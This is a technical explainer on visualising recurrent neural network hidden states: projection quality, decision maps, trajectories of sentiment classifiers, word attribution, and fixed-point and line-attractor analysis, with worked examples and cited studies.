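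Trustworthiness can be worked out by hand for the four states on the PCA line, with k = 1. In the full space the state after "was" is nearest to the state after "the", but on the line it is nearest to the state after "movie". The states after "the" and "movie" also get the wrong nearest neighbour. Each of the three false neighbours ranks second in the full space and so adds 1 to the sum. Multiplying the sum of 3 by the factor 1/8 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a trustworthiness of 0.625. Continuity happens to be the same. With 20,000 states, a high score can hide a badly mapped area, so it helps to plot each state's penalty. A Utrecht University project page shows such maps for images, with dark lines between points that have many false neighbours.

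For hidden states, a score over all neighbours can also be misleadingly good. If most of a state's true neighbours are the states at the preceding and following words of the same review, a map that keeps these together scores well even if it places the reviews badly relative to one another. Counting only neighbours from other reviews avoids this problem.

No method avoids such errors altogether. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* cites a proof that every method of drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents the neighbourhoods of almost all inputs. It also cites experiments in which t-SNE failed to show real clusters, even after reasonable tuning.

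### Why a straight border can look mixed

A border that is flat and sharp in the full space may look blurred on a map. In the three-unit network from the previous section, classes A and B meet where 3h_1 − √3h_2 = 0. On a map that shows only the first and third units, the states (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) fall on the same spot, although the readout assigns the first to A and the second to B. Every state with h_1 above 0.58 belongs to A, and every state with h_1 below 0 belongs to B or C, but between these values all three classes can occur at the same spot.

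On a PCA map, a researcher can calculate how much of a border's direction is visible. Let d = r_i − r_j, the difference between the readout vectors of the two classes, or the single readout vector w if there is only one output. The share of its squared length that lies in the plotted plane is

s = ((v_1·d)² + (v_2·d)²) / |d|²

The same formula works for two axes other than the principal components if they are perpendicular and have length 1. In the example, d is (3, −√3, 0), so a map of the first and third units has a share of 9/12, or 0.75. A map of the first two units has a share of 1 and shows the border as a sharp line. For comparison, planes chosen at random in a space with 100 units have an average share of 0.02.

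A high share isn't enough if the states vary greatly along the part that is missing from the map. The principal components are uncorrelated, so the variance of the logit difference splits neatly between them. The share of that variance visible on the map is

(λ_1(v_1·d)² + λ_2(v_2·d)²) / (dᵀCd)

For the four-word review, the single PCA axis captures 79% of the squared length of w but 93% of the variance of the logit. The remaining 7% of the variance includes the difference between "movie" and "was".

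These formulas do not apply to t-SNE or UMAP, which have no fixed plane. A check that works for any projection compares the predicted classes of neighbours before and after. With c_i for the class that the readout gives to state i, and N_k(i) for its k nearest neighbours, the agreement is

A(k) = 1 / (mk) × Σ_i Σ_{j∈N_k(i)} [c_i = c_j]

where the bracket is 1 if the classes match and 0 if they do not. Calculate it once with neighbours in the full space and once with neighbours on the map. If the agreement is 0.95 in the full space and 0.80 on the map, the projection has mixed classes that were apart. If it is 0.80 in both, the mixing was already present in the distances between the states. An agreement that is higher on the map means the projection has made the classes look tidier than they are. The baseline matters too. If 70% of the states belong to one of two classes, random neighbours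 agree 58% of the time.

Schulz and colleagues used a similar check on the map alone. They took 300 test images in ten categories, labelled them with the output of an image classifier, and predicted each label from the five nearest points on the map. With UMAP based on ordinary distances between the images, the predictions were correct for 18.3% of the images, not far above chance. With a distance that also took the classifier's output into account, they were correct for 96.3%. The second figure is high partly because the distance already includes the predictions that the check is meant to recover. Distances between hidden states one layer before the output are also much more informative about that output than distances between raw images, so a review network should do much better than 18.3% even with ordinary distances.

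### Criticism of common practice

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. Drawing on earlier experiments and user studies, they concluded that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. For comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes, they recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, a method that keeps distances on the map as close as possible to the original ones. But the papers often used t-SNE and UMAP for those comparisons too, and more than 40% gave no reason for their choice of projection.

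Three of 12 interviewed researchers who used such maps said they chose UMAP because reviewers might object to an alternative. Jeon and colleagues see limited knowledge of the methods as the main cause, and found that years of published warnings had done little to change practice.

The criticism applies most directly to how hidden-state maps separate classes. A t-SNE map can show that two classes mix, but a wide gap between them is poor evidence that they are far apart in the network's hidden space. The length of a line between successive states is an equally unreliable measure of distance, as Garcia and colleagues noticed on their own map.

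The case against the two methods has limits. Jeon and colleagues judged whether a method suited a task without considering settings such as perplexity, which can change a map considerably, because nearly all the papers they reviewed omitted them. They also found that about half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling were unsuitable, so switching methods doesn't by itself solve the problem. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business used linear projections like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, so the heavy reliance on t-SNE may be particular to visual analytics.

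Jeon and colleagues list improved tools such as densMAP, which preserves density better than UMAP, and UMATO, which better preserves distances between points. They also cite advice to start t-SNE from a PCA map instead of random positions. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) argues that analysts should see how much a map varies between runs, because on some datasets the clusters and outliers change each time. On other datasets, the map stays extremely stable even though it is fitting noise, so agreement between runs does not show that a pattern exists in the full space.

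### Decision maps

A coloured scatterplot leaves gaps between the points, which a decision map fills by colouring every pixel. The program projects the data onto the plane and lays a grid of pixels over the result. It then uses an inverse projection, a function that maps positions on the plane to points in the full space, to find a point for each pixel. It runs the classifier on that point and gives the pixel the colour of the predicted class. For hidden states, the classifier would be the readout.

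The original decision boundary map method fitted the projection and its inverse separately. Oliveira and colleagues found that this produced jagged borders and small false islands of colour. In their supervised decision boundary maps, one neural network learns the projection and its inverse together and also uses the class labels. The maps were 300 by 300 pixels and could show the classifier's confidence as brightness. On artificial data, logistic regression, which has flat borders like those of a linear readout, produced almost perfectly straight borders on the map. They also mapped classifiers for Reuters news, but each article was represented by a list of 5,000 word statistics, so the map showed the input space, not hidden states.

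Schulz and colleagues took a different approach in DeepView. They divide the straight line between two data points x and y into short steps, with p_0 = x at one end and p_n = y at the other, and add up

(1 − λ) d_JS(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ |p_{i−1} − p_i|

Here f gives the class probabilities, d_JS measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ (unrelated to the eigenvalues) sets the balance between d_JS and ordinary distance. UMAP then uses the totals as distances. In the three-unit network, state P lies much closer to R than to Q, although only Q shares P's output. With λ = 0.1, the DeepView distance is 0.18 from P to Q and about 0.23 from P to R, so Q becomes the closer state. With λ = 0.65, the value Schulz and colleagues used for their image classifiers, P is still much closer to R than to Q.

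To map a pixel back to the full space, DeepView computes a weighted average of anchor points there, giving more weight to anchors close to the pixel. On the ten-category images, the classifier gave the original and reconstructed points the same class in 99.5% of cases for points used to fit this inverse mapping, and in 83.3% for other points. The lower figure is more relevant because a decision map adds to a scatterplot by filling in the areas between data points. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) has since applied DeepView to language models that read a whole text at once. Schulz and colleagues left open how to adapt their distance measure to temporal data.

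Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, identified a more basic problem. An inverse projection maps a flat grid onto a surface in the full space. The map shows the classifier's behaviour only on that surface, so a border on the map is just the line where the surface cuts through the real border. They demonstrated this on a dataset of three flower measurements, where they could draw the surface inside the full space. A decision tree had split one class into two separate blocks, but only one of the three mapping methods showed both.

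For data with more features, they took small neighbourhoods of reconstructed points and counted the principal components needed to cover most of the variance. The count was always about two, whatever the method and the number of dimensions. DeepView's surface stayed closer to the data points than the surfaces from the other two methods, which were smoother. *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections*, a follow-up, confirmed this trade-off.

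Better maps of the same kind still have this limit. *ShapDBM* (2026) builds its map from scores for how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. In one test on images, this raised the share of data points that landed in the right coloured area from 25.3% to 85.4%, though small islands remained. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) stores the information lost in the projection as 16 extra numbers per point, which a user can change to pull the surface towards a chosen data point. This shows the user more of the space, but only one surface at a time, and the demonstrations use images, where a person can judge whether a reconstructed point looks plausible.

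With PCA and a linear readout, the surface is a flat slice and the calculation is exact. The pixel at (z_1, z_2) corresponds to the hidden state h̄ + z_1v_1 + z_2v_2, and the borders on the slice are straight lines. Saved states usually lie off the slice, so a point can have a different colour from the pixel beneath it. In the three-unit network, on a slice along the first and third units, the border between A and B is at h_1 = 0.12 if the second unit is 0.2, and at h_1 = 0.40 if it is 0.7. Drawing several slices shows this shift. With a linear readout, each class has a convex region, which a curved surface can leave and enter again, so any islands on the decision map come from the inverse projection. With nonlinear layers after the hidden state, islands may also be real, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the map alone.

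## Following one sequence through the map

A coloured map of hidden states contains points from many reviews. To show how the network processed one review, a program connects that review's projected states with lines in reading order. This trajectory shows at which words the expected prediction changed and where on the map the hidden state was at each change.

### Drawing the trajectory

In *ProjectionPathExplorer*, Hinterreiter, Steinparz and colleagues (2020) drew such lines for chess games, solutions of Rubik's cube and the training of neural networks. The lines depend only on the order of the states, not on the time between them. All the sequences must share one projection, because maps fitted separately would have different layouts. Hinterreiter and colleagues argue that a single path is hard to interpret without many others around it. A recurrent classifier suits this kind of comparison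 because every review starts from the same hidden state, as every chess game starts from the same board, so two trajectories separate only once the words differ.

When a user selects a review, the tool by Garcia and colleagues fades all the other points and colours each segment of the review's line by the expected prediction at the segment's starting point. The colours therefore lag one word behind. In "the movie was great", the expected predictions are 0.35, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.86. The word "great" raises the expected prediction from 0.51 to 0.86, but its segment has the neutral colour of 0.51. No segment has the colour of 0.86, because none starts at the last state. When the line changes colour, the word that caused the change is the one whose segment comes just before it. Users can also switch the line to shades of grey that show the passage of time, which helps when its colours blend into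 the points behind it.

The first word has no segment because the saved states begin after it. Balasubramanian (2022), in *Visual Analysis of a Machine Learning Approach Applied to Turbulence Data*, added the zero starting state to a map of this kind, and all the trajectories then began at the same point.

Some tools, including ProjectionPathExplorer, round off the corners with smooth curves. Curves are easier to follow where many lines cross, but they suggest gradual movement, while the network goes directly from one state to the next. A wide curve can also pass over parts of the map that the review never reached. Garcia and colleagues kept straight segments so that users could see the exact points.

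On a PCA map, the segment joining two hidden states is the projection of the straight line between them, and with a linear readout, the logit changes at a constant rate along that line. On a t-SNE map, the segment corresponds to nothing in the full space. A segment that crosses a positive area between two negative states is not evidence that the prediction was briefly positive.

### One hundred film reviews

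Garcia and colleagues trained their film-review classifier on the IMDB data included with the Keras software library. The classifier had one LSTM layer of 100 units and classified 85% of reviews correctly. Their map of the first 100 reviews shows expected predictions near 0 in pink, those near 1 in blue and uncertain ones in grey, so the apparent band of states runs from pink to blue.

Typical trajectories started in the neutral region and moved almost immediately to one end of the band. In one positive review, "powerful" was the first word to make the prediction clearly positive, and "wonderfully", "strong" and "fascinating" produced especially large jumps. The network classified another review as negative from the beginning. The prediction stayed fairly neutral for a lukewarm positive review that had favourable remarks at the start and end and a negative statement in the middle.

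Another review was positive overall but used negative words through most of the text. The network's hidden state alternated between regions of high and low expected prediction and settled on the positive side only near the end. The final output alone would not distinguish this review from one that was positive throughout. But some of the movement may be temporary, because much of a strong word's first effect on the logit can fade, as in the Yelp network described earlier. A series of strong words could therefore move the hidden state further than their lasting effect would.

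The best-known trajectory in the article follows a review that the network correctly classified as negative. The expected prediction jumped to a highly positive value when the network read the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing earlier in the sentence was favourable. Garcia and colleagues consider this an undesired bias, because a classifier of opinions should not depend on who appears in the film. The trajectory shows where the rise occurred, but that step also depends on the earlier words still held in the state. One review cannot establish whether the network reacts to this name everywhere, to any name in that position, or only to this combination of words. Putting other names into the same sentence would help distinguish these possibilities.

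The network also misclassified a negative review as positive. Its expected predictions leaned negative in the first half and switched to positive in the second, where the reviewer named an actor and described a different, better film. The review ended with "academy award winner", so no later words could reverse the prediction. Adding empty padding steps after the last word could test this explanation. A return to a negative output would mean that the effect of the last words was temporary, while an output that stayed positive would mean that the network had kept the praise for the other film as evidence about this one.

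At 85% accuracy, the classifier can be expected to misclassify about 15 of 100 reviews, and the article traces one of these errors. The trajectories are illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often names or misleading endings affect the classifier.

### Jumps and the lengths of segments

A jump is a large distance between successive hidden states, measured in all 100 dimensions:

d_t = |h_t − h_{t−1}|

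Garcia and colleagues added a bar chart of these distances, with one bar per word, which they call a histogram. The user sets a threshold, drawn as a horizontal line across the bars, and the tool labels the trajectory with every word whose bar rises above it. The labels therefore depend on distances in the full space, unlike the segments beside them.

In the Kristy Swanson review, the bars showed that the hidden state moved further in the step drawn as a long blue segment at the top of the map than in the step drawn as a pink segment on the left, though the pink segment looked like a large jump. Such mismatches are expected on a t-SNE map.

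Garcia and colleagues report that large jumps often push the prediction further towards one class, usually at words that are common in texts of that class. They note that the first few words tend to have more impact because the network has little information yet, so a single threshold for the whole review may select a disproportionate number of early words. The tool can instead label words where the expected prediction changes strongly or switches class. These labels can differ from those for jumps, because the readout responds to movement in only some directions.

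### How much a step changes the output

The term for each word in RNNVis, w·Δh_t, is the change in the logit y at that step:

y_t − y_{t−1} = w·(h_t − h_{t−1}) = w·Δh_t

The dot product equals |w| |Δh_t| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and the readout vector, so the effect of a step depends on its direction as well as its length.

Suppose a network has w = (3, 0) and its current logit is 0, which gives a probability of 0.50. The step (0.1, 1.0) has a length of about 1.0 but raises the logit by only 0.3, which brings the probability to 0.57. From the same state, the step (0.5, 0) is half as long but raises the logit by 1.5, which brings the probability to 0.82. A distance threshold of 0.8 would label the first word but not the second, although the second changes the logit five times as much.

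The effect on the probability also depends on where the step begins. From a logit of 3, the same increase of 1.5 moves the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. Late in a one-sided review, a strong word may therefore hardly change the colour of the trajectory, even though it moves the logit as much as before. With several classes, the corresponding quantity is (r_i − r_j)·Δh_t, the change in the difference between the logits of classes i and j.

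Over a whole review of T words, the changes add up to the final logit minus the initial one:

Σ_t w·Δh_t = w·(h_T − h_0) = y_T − y_0

In the four-word review, h_0 is zero and the logit before the first word is the constant, −0.5. The changes in the logit add up to 2.31, which brings it to 1.81. The table below gives each word's change in the logit, the length of its step, and the effect of removing the word and rerunning the network on the other three.

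| Word | Length of step | Change in logit | Logit with the word minus logit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| movie | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| was | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| great | 0.72 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

"Movie" and "was" move the hidden state equally far, but "was" changes the logit nearly seven times as much and in the opposite direction. A threshold of 0.45 on the trajectory would label both words as jumps.

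### Why a word's term differs from the effect of deleting it

The last two columns agree only for "great". Removing "was" lowers the final logit by only 0.18, because much of its 0.75 comes from the network's update of what "movie" had left in the state. Without "was", the network makes a similar update one word later. For "movie", the two columns have opposite signs. The logit falls when the network reads the word, but the word leaves a value in the second unit that later passes into the first unit and slightly raises the final logit.

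Still, the term w·Δh_t is exactly the logit for the text up to and including word t, minus the logit for the text up to the word before. Deletion instead compares the complete text with and without the word, so it includes everything the word changes later on. The two comparisons are identical for the last word but can differ for any other, and the deletion effects need not add up to the total change in the logit. In the table, they add up to about 2.0, while the total change is 2.31.

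The exact sum also doesn't show that the terms assign the right credit to each word. Any quantity recorded after every word has the same property, including the probability itself. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, gave two different divisions of the same LSTM output, both exact. The final hidden state of an LSTM is h_T = o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T), where o_T is the output gate, c_T is the cell state and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. With readout vector r, their cell-difference score for word j is

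r·(o_T ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_{j−1})))

This score resembles the terms of a trajectory, except that it uses the output gate of the last step for every word. It ignores what the forget gates do to a word's contribution after the network has read it. Murdoch and Szlam found that it often marked words as important when they were not. For their other score, they first calculated how much of each word's input survives to the end:

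e_j = f_{j+1} ⊙ … ⊙ f_T ⊙ i_j ⊙ g_j

Here i_j is the input gate, g_j is the new content at word j, and the f's are the forget gates at all later words. These amounts add up to c_T. If s_j is the sum of the first j of them, the score for word j is

r·(o_T ⊙ (tanh(s_j) − tanh(s_{j−1})))

In this example, an LSTM has one unit, a readout weight of 3, no constant and a fully open output gate. At the first word, it writes 1.0 into the cell. At the second, it keeps a tenth of that and adds 0.5, so the cell ends at 0.6 and the logit at 1.61. The cell-difference score is 2.28 for the first word and −0.67 for the second. With the forget gates included, the scores are 0.30 and 1.31. Both pairs add up to 1.61, but they differ on which word supports the prediction. If the second word's gates stay the same, deleting the first word lowers the logit by 0.22 and deleting the second raises it by 0.67, so neither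 pair of scores matches both deletions.

To test the scores on real data, Murdoch and Szlam searched for short phrases that consistently scored highly for one class. They then built a simple classifier that returns the class of the highest-ranked phrase it finds in a text. On Yelp reviews, where the LSTM was 95.3% accurate, the classifier reached 86.5% with phrases from the scores that include forget gates, 81.2% with phrases from cell differences, and 65.0% with phrases chosen by the gradient of the output. On shorter film-review sentences, cell differences did slightly better than the scores with forget gates, at 77.4% against 76.2%, perhaps because fewer later words could overwrite the effect of earlier ones.

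The accuracies show that the scores can be used to find useful phrases, but not that the scores measure a word's effect in a particular text. For example, the simple classifier labeled a negative review positive because it contained the phrase "gets the job done", while the LSTM classified the review correctly.

Adding up the terms of any phrase on a trajectory has the same limitation. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, discuss a Yelp review with the words "used to be my favorite". "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, but its scores in this review were negative or neutral under the method that includes forget gates and under several others. Their alternative, contextual decomposition, splits the hidden state into a part due only to a chosen phrase and a part that involves any other word. It gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative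 one.

Murdoch and colleagues then looked at film reviews in which a long phrase had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, with 1 as the best possible result. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74. A method called leave-one-out, which replaces words with zeros, scored 0.58, and summing the word scores with forget gates gave 0. A method does well in this comparison if it recovers what a phrase means by itself. Someone who wants to know how "favorite" affected this particular prediction may reasonably prefer a score that depends on the word's context.

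Contextual decomposition doesn't calculate the effect of deleting a word either. According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), it can only approximate a word's impact, because the contributions of different words interact nonlinearly. There is also more than one way to remove a word. In the four-word review, deleting "was" lowers the logit by 0.18, but replacing its vector with zeros lowers it by only 0.06, because the network still makes an update at that position.

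### Trajectories for numerical forecasts

A recurrent network can also predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's air pollution. With a linear readout, the output is y = w·h + b, which gives each hidden state a forecast in the units of that quantity. The map then has no decision regions, and its colours run from low to high forecasts. Because there is no sigmoid, a given step changes the forecast by the same amount wherever it starts. If w is (40, 10) and the output is in micrograms per cubic metre, a step of (0.3, 0.2) raises the forecast by 14, whether it was 20 or 80 before.

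The changes still add up to the final forecast minus the initial one, but they can be harder to interpret than in a film review, where the network predicts the same opinion throughout. Suppose a network receives hourly pollution readings and forecasts the level six hours after the last one. After reading 10, it forecasts hour 16, and after reading 11, it forecasts hour 17. The change between the two forecasts therefore reflects both the new reading and the different target hour.

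Balasubramanian's turbulence map shows trajectories for a network with numerical output. A GRU with 64 units took short series of velocities as input and predicted correction terms for a simulation of turbulent flow. He ran 500 series of ten steps through it and used t-SNE to place the 5,000 hidden states on a plane. The lines connecting the states are coloured by time step, so they show how the states spread out as the network processes a series, but not which areas lead to high or low predictions. Colouring by prediction would require a separate map for each output. Each state would also have to be run through the layers between the GRU and the output, because w·Δh applies only to a linear readout.

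*Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents MultiRNNExplorer, a tool for interpreting recurrent neural networks that forecast air pollution. The team developed it with researchers who forecast five pollutants at 16 monitoring stations in Hong Kong. The input for each hour includes pollutant levels and weather readings from 40 areas around a station. The networks trained on data from 2015 to 2017, and the tool displays 8,375 test cases from 2018.

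Each point on its t-SNE map is a whole case, coloured on a scale from low to high forecast. The position depends on how sensitive the forecast is to the inputs. For input k at hour t, the tool calculates

|∂y / ∂x_{t,k}|

A forecast's sensitivity to an input is the size of the change in the forecast per unit of a very small change in that input. The tool adds up the sensitivities within groups of similar inputs and runs t-SNE on the totals for every hour. Two cases are therefore close on the map if their forecasts are sensitive to the same groups at the same hours, even if their hidden states are far apart. The map doesn't show hidden-state trajectories, but charts beside it show how the sensitivities change from hour to hour.

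For fine particles (PM2.5), autumn and winter cases gathered in one part of the map and summer cases in another. Shen and colleagues selected a group of January 2018 cases with high forecasts and found that the forecasts were most sensitive to wind speed and particle levels. In a representative case with a low forecast, only nearby particle levels in the most recent hours mattered much. The researchers they worked with found this plausible, since moderate winter winds carry pollution to Hong Kong from the industrial Pearl River Delta.

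The charts also suggested a difference in memory, since a GRU remained sensitive to PM2.5 readings from the first three hours of the input and an ungated network did not. The GRU's mean squared error for PM2.5 was also lower, at 4.32 against 5.31. Shen and colleagues conclude that the GRU retains information for longer.

These sensitivities are closer to deletion than to the terms of a trajectory, because each one measures how an early input affects the final forecast through all the later updates. But they describe only very small changes, and the forecast may respond differently if a pollutant reading doubles or disappears. The absolute value also doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the forecast.

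## Fixed points and attractors behind the regions

A trajectory shows where the words of one review moved the hidden state. Whether the network can keep the state there while it reads the next hundred words depends on the update F. If F returns almost the same state whenever a word carries no evidence, the network remembers the review so far. If F pulls the state back towards a resting value, the evidence fades. Researchers study this by looking for fixed points, hidden states that satisfy

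h* = F(h*, x)

for a constant input x. Studies of text classifiers usually set x to zero, which amounts to running the network without words.

The small network that processed "the movie was great" has only one fixed point at zero input, the state (0, 0). Both units lose part of their value at every step, so every state decays toward that point. The logit there is the constant, −0.5, and the probability of "positive" is 0.38. With enough padding at the end, this network would classify any review as negative. A better classifier needs many fixed points, some on each side of the border.

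### Searching for slow points

A trained network with hundreds of units is too complicated for anyone to solve the equation for h* directly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, traces the usual method to work by David Sussillo and Omri Barak in 2013, who turned the search into a minimisation problem. In the version that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used, the quantity to minimise is

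q(h) = |h − F(h, 0)|² / N

where N is the number of hidden units. It is zero at a fixed point and small wherever one update hardly moves the state. The search has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on test texts and save the hidden states it visits.
2. Start from one of these states and adjust the numbers in h, with the network's weights fixed, until q stops falling. Repeat this from many other states.
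3. Keep the results whose q is below a chosen threshold.
4. At each remaining point, calculate how F responds to small changes in the hidden state.

Starting the search for fixed points from states the network has visited keeps the search in the part of the space that the network uses. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo started from 10,000 visited states, and Aitken and colleagues added random noise to the starting states to cover nearby states as well.

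Most of the results are slow points, where the state still moves a little. In a network with 100 units, a q of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a step of length 0.001. A state that took steps of that length in one direction would travel 0.175 over a review of 175 words, the average length in the Yelp data. Whether that is negligible depends on how far a word such as "great" moves the state.

Thresholds for accepting a point as fixed differ widely between studies. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts points where the squared length of the step is below 10⁻¹⁰. *JEDI* (2026), which fits networks to recordings of brain activity, uses a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for one simulated task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from the motor cortex. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) keeps the 100 slowest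 of about 1,000 candidates for its stability analysis.

Aitken and colleagues base the criterion on the task, which is easier to justify. They count a point as slow if its step is shorter than 1 divided by the average document length. In a network for news articles averaging 35 words, the points they identified were at least ten times slower than this limit, so a state there would drift by no more than about 0.1 over an article. They couldn't determine from their experiments whether any of these points were exactly fixed.

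### Memory times

Close to a fixed point h*, a linear formula approximates the update:

h_t − h* ≈ J_rec (h_{t−1} − h*) + J_inp x_t

J_rec and J_inp are Jacobians, matrices of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j of J_rec is the rate at which unit i's value after the update changes with unit j's value before it. J_inp contains the corresponding rates for the numbers in the word's vector.

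Along an eigenvector of J_rec, each update multiplies a displacement by the eigenvalue λ. After k words without further input, the size of that displacement is |λ|^k times what it was. Setting this equal to e^{−k/τ} gives the memory time

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

which is the number of words after which about 37% of the displacement remains. If |λ| is greater than 1, the displacement grows and the fixed point is unstable in that direction.

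| λ | Memory time in words | Left after 20 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 82% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 12% | about 0.000001% |

A network needs an eigenvalue within a few thousandths of 1 to carry evidence across a whole review. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, the effect of the first word almost disappears by the end. The small example network has eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.5 at (0, 0), which give memory times of 4.5 words and 1.4 words.

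The linear formula also separates the effects of different words. A word with vector x changes the state k words later by

Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)

Each index a stands for one mode, which consists of an eigenvalue and its two eigenvectors. The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the word's push enters the mode, and the right eigenvector r_a is the direction in which the mode stores it. In the example network, the slower mode has ℓ = (1, 0.67) and r = (1, 0). It stores everything in the first unit, but a push on the second unit contributes two thirds as much as an equal push on the first. The vector of "movie", (0.1, 0.6), therefore puts 0.5 into this mode, and 0.4 of that comes from the second unit.

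These formulas are reliable only near the fixed point. The linear approximation at (0, 0) predicts that "movie" raises the final logit of "the movie was great" by 0.51, but in the full network, replacing the vector for "movie" with zeros lowers the logit by only 0.04. The word "great" pushes the first unit to 0.88, where tanh is nearly flat, so the earlier contribution from "movie" has little effect on the logit.

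### A line of slow points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to LSTMs, GRUs, ungated networks and update-gate networks, a simpler gated design. They trained each type on reviews from Yelp and IMDB and on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each architecture, they found about 500 slow points with q below 10⁻⁸, and other thresholds gave similar results.

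The Yelp LSTM's visited states varied mostly in two or three dimensions, and its slow points lay along a curve whose main direction was aligned with the readout vector. When the researchers started the network from random visited states and gave it no input, the state almost stopped moving within a few steps. Such a curve is called a line attractor, because nearby states move towards it and states on it barely move.

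The eigenvalues fit this description. At the slow points of the Yelp LSTM, the slowest mode had a memory time of about 1,000 words and the next two of about 100, while the others faded faster. The slowest mode pointed along the curve. Positive words pushed it one way and negative words the other, and neutral words had little effect, wherever on the curve the state was. In the linear approximation, a word changes the logit k words later by roughly

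λ_1^k (w · r_1)(ℓ_1 · J_inp x)

With λ_1 close to 1, a word's position in the review hardly matters. The network therefore works much like a counter that adds up positive and negative words, and the readout turns the count into a prediction.

A line attractor allows a network to remain undecided. If a review has an expected prediction of 0.55, the prediction stays near 0.55 through a run of neutral words until more evidence arrives. If the network had only two attracting fixed points, one in each decision region, the hidden state would drift to the positive one during those words, although the text had not become more favourable. A line attractor would produce a continuous band like the one from negative to positive in the IMDB map by Garcia and colleagues, but only a fixed-point search on that network could confirm that it has one.

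### Limits of the linear account

To test the approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated each next state from the nearest slow point and compared it with the state the full LSTM produced. The error was around 10% of the length of the hidden state. Many words move the state only slightly, so even an error of this size may be comparable to the movement the approximation is meant to predict. A useful comparison would be the error from assuming that the state does not move.

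The linearised LSTM's errors accumulated over many steps, and its trajectory diverged from the original's. It was also a much worse classifier than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear updates can solve most of the problem, and the failure comes from approximating this particular network.

The researchers also trained a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights regardless of order. The table shows the test accuracies in percent.

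| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Ungated network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

In the 2020 study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, an LSTM reached 91.59% accuracy on IMDB against 89.47% for word counts, but the other three networks stayed within 0.2 points of the word-count baseline. These results make counting a plausible account of what the networks do, although models with equal accuracy can reach their answers in different ways. On Yelp, the gated networks had an advantage of about two points that counting cannot explain.

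The ungated Yelp network also departed from the common pattern, with an unstable oscillation in its hidden states.

### Triangles, planes and cubes

With more than two classes, the slow points usually extend beyond a single line. Aitken and colleagues found that in networks that sort news articles into three classes, the slow points fill a triangle like the one formed by the hidden states, with two slow modes lying in its plane. On artificial languages with up to ten classes, N classes gave an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a line segment for two, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Networks that sort news articles into four classes produced an approximate tetrahedron.

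The number is N − 1 because the softmax discards the total evidence. For example, if a network counts the evidence for three classes along three perpendicular readout vectors and uses the counts as logits, the counts (5, 2, 1) and (7, 4, 3) give the same probabilities.

Subtracting the average from each set of counts gives (2.33, −0.67, −1.67) in both cases. These three numbers always add up to zero, which leaves a plane. The readout vectors, originally (1, 0, 0) and so on, become (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and its two rearrangements, at 120 degrees to one another. For N classes the angle θ satisfies

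cos θ = −1 / (N − 1)

which gives 109.5 degrees for four classes. Aitken and colleagues measured almost exactly these angles in networks trained on the artificial languages. The argument shows that N − 1 numbers are enough, but a network may use more, and some did when the penalty on large weights was weak.

Star ratings need fewer dimensions than the same number of unrelated classes. Five unrelated classes would need four, but in a GRU that classified Yelp reviews from one to five stars, two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance and the slow points lay in a plane. One direction corresponded roughly to how favourable a word was and the other to its intensity, so "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. Networks that distinguished only one, three and five stars also used a plane, but three unrelated classes would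 do the same, so the five-star result is stronger evidence that ordered classes need fewer dimensions.

This reduction can be predicted from the training texts, without examining a network. Aitken and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in each class and applied latent semantic analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these counts. In reviews rated from one to five stars, a word common in one-star reviews also tends to be common in two-star reviews, so its five counts are not independent. Two directions explained more than 95% of the variation. For three kinds of news, the analysis also found two directions, with the classes arranged as in the network's readout vectors.

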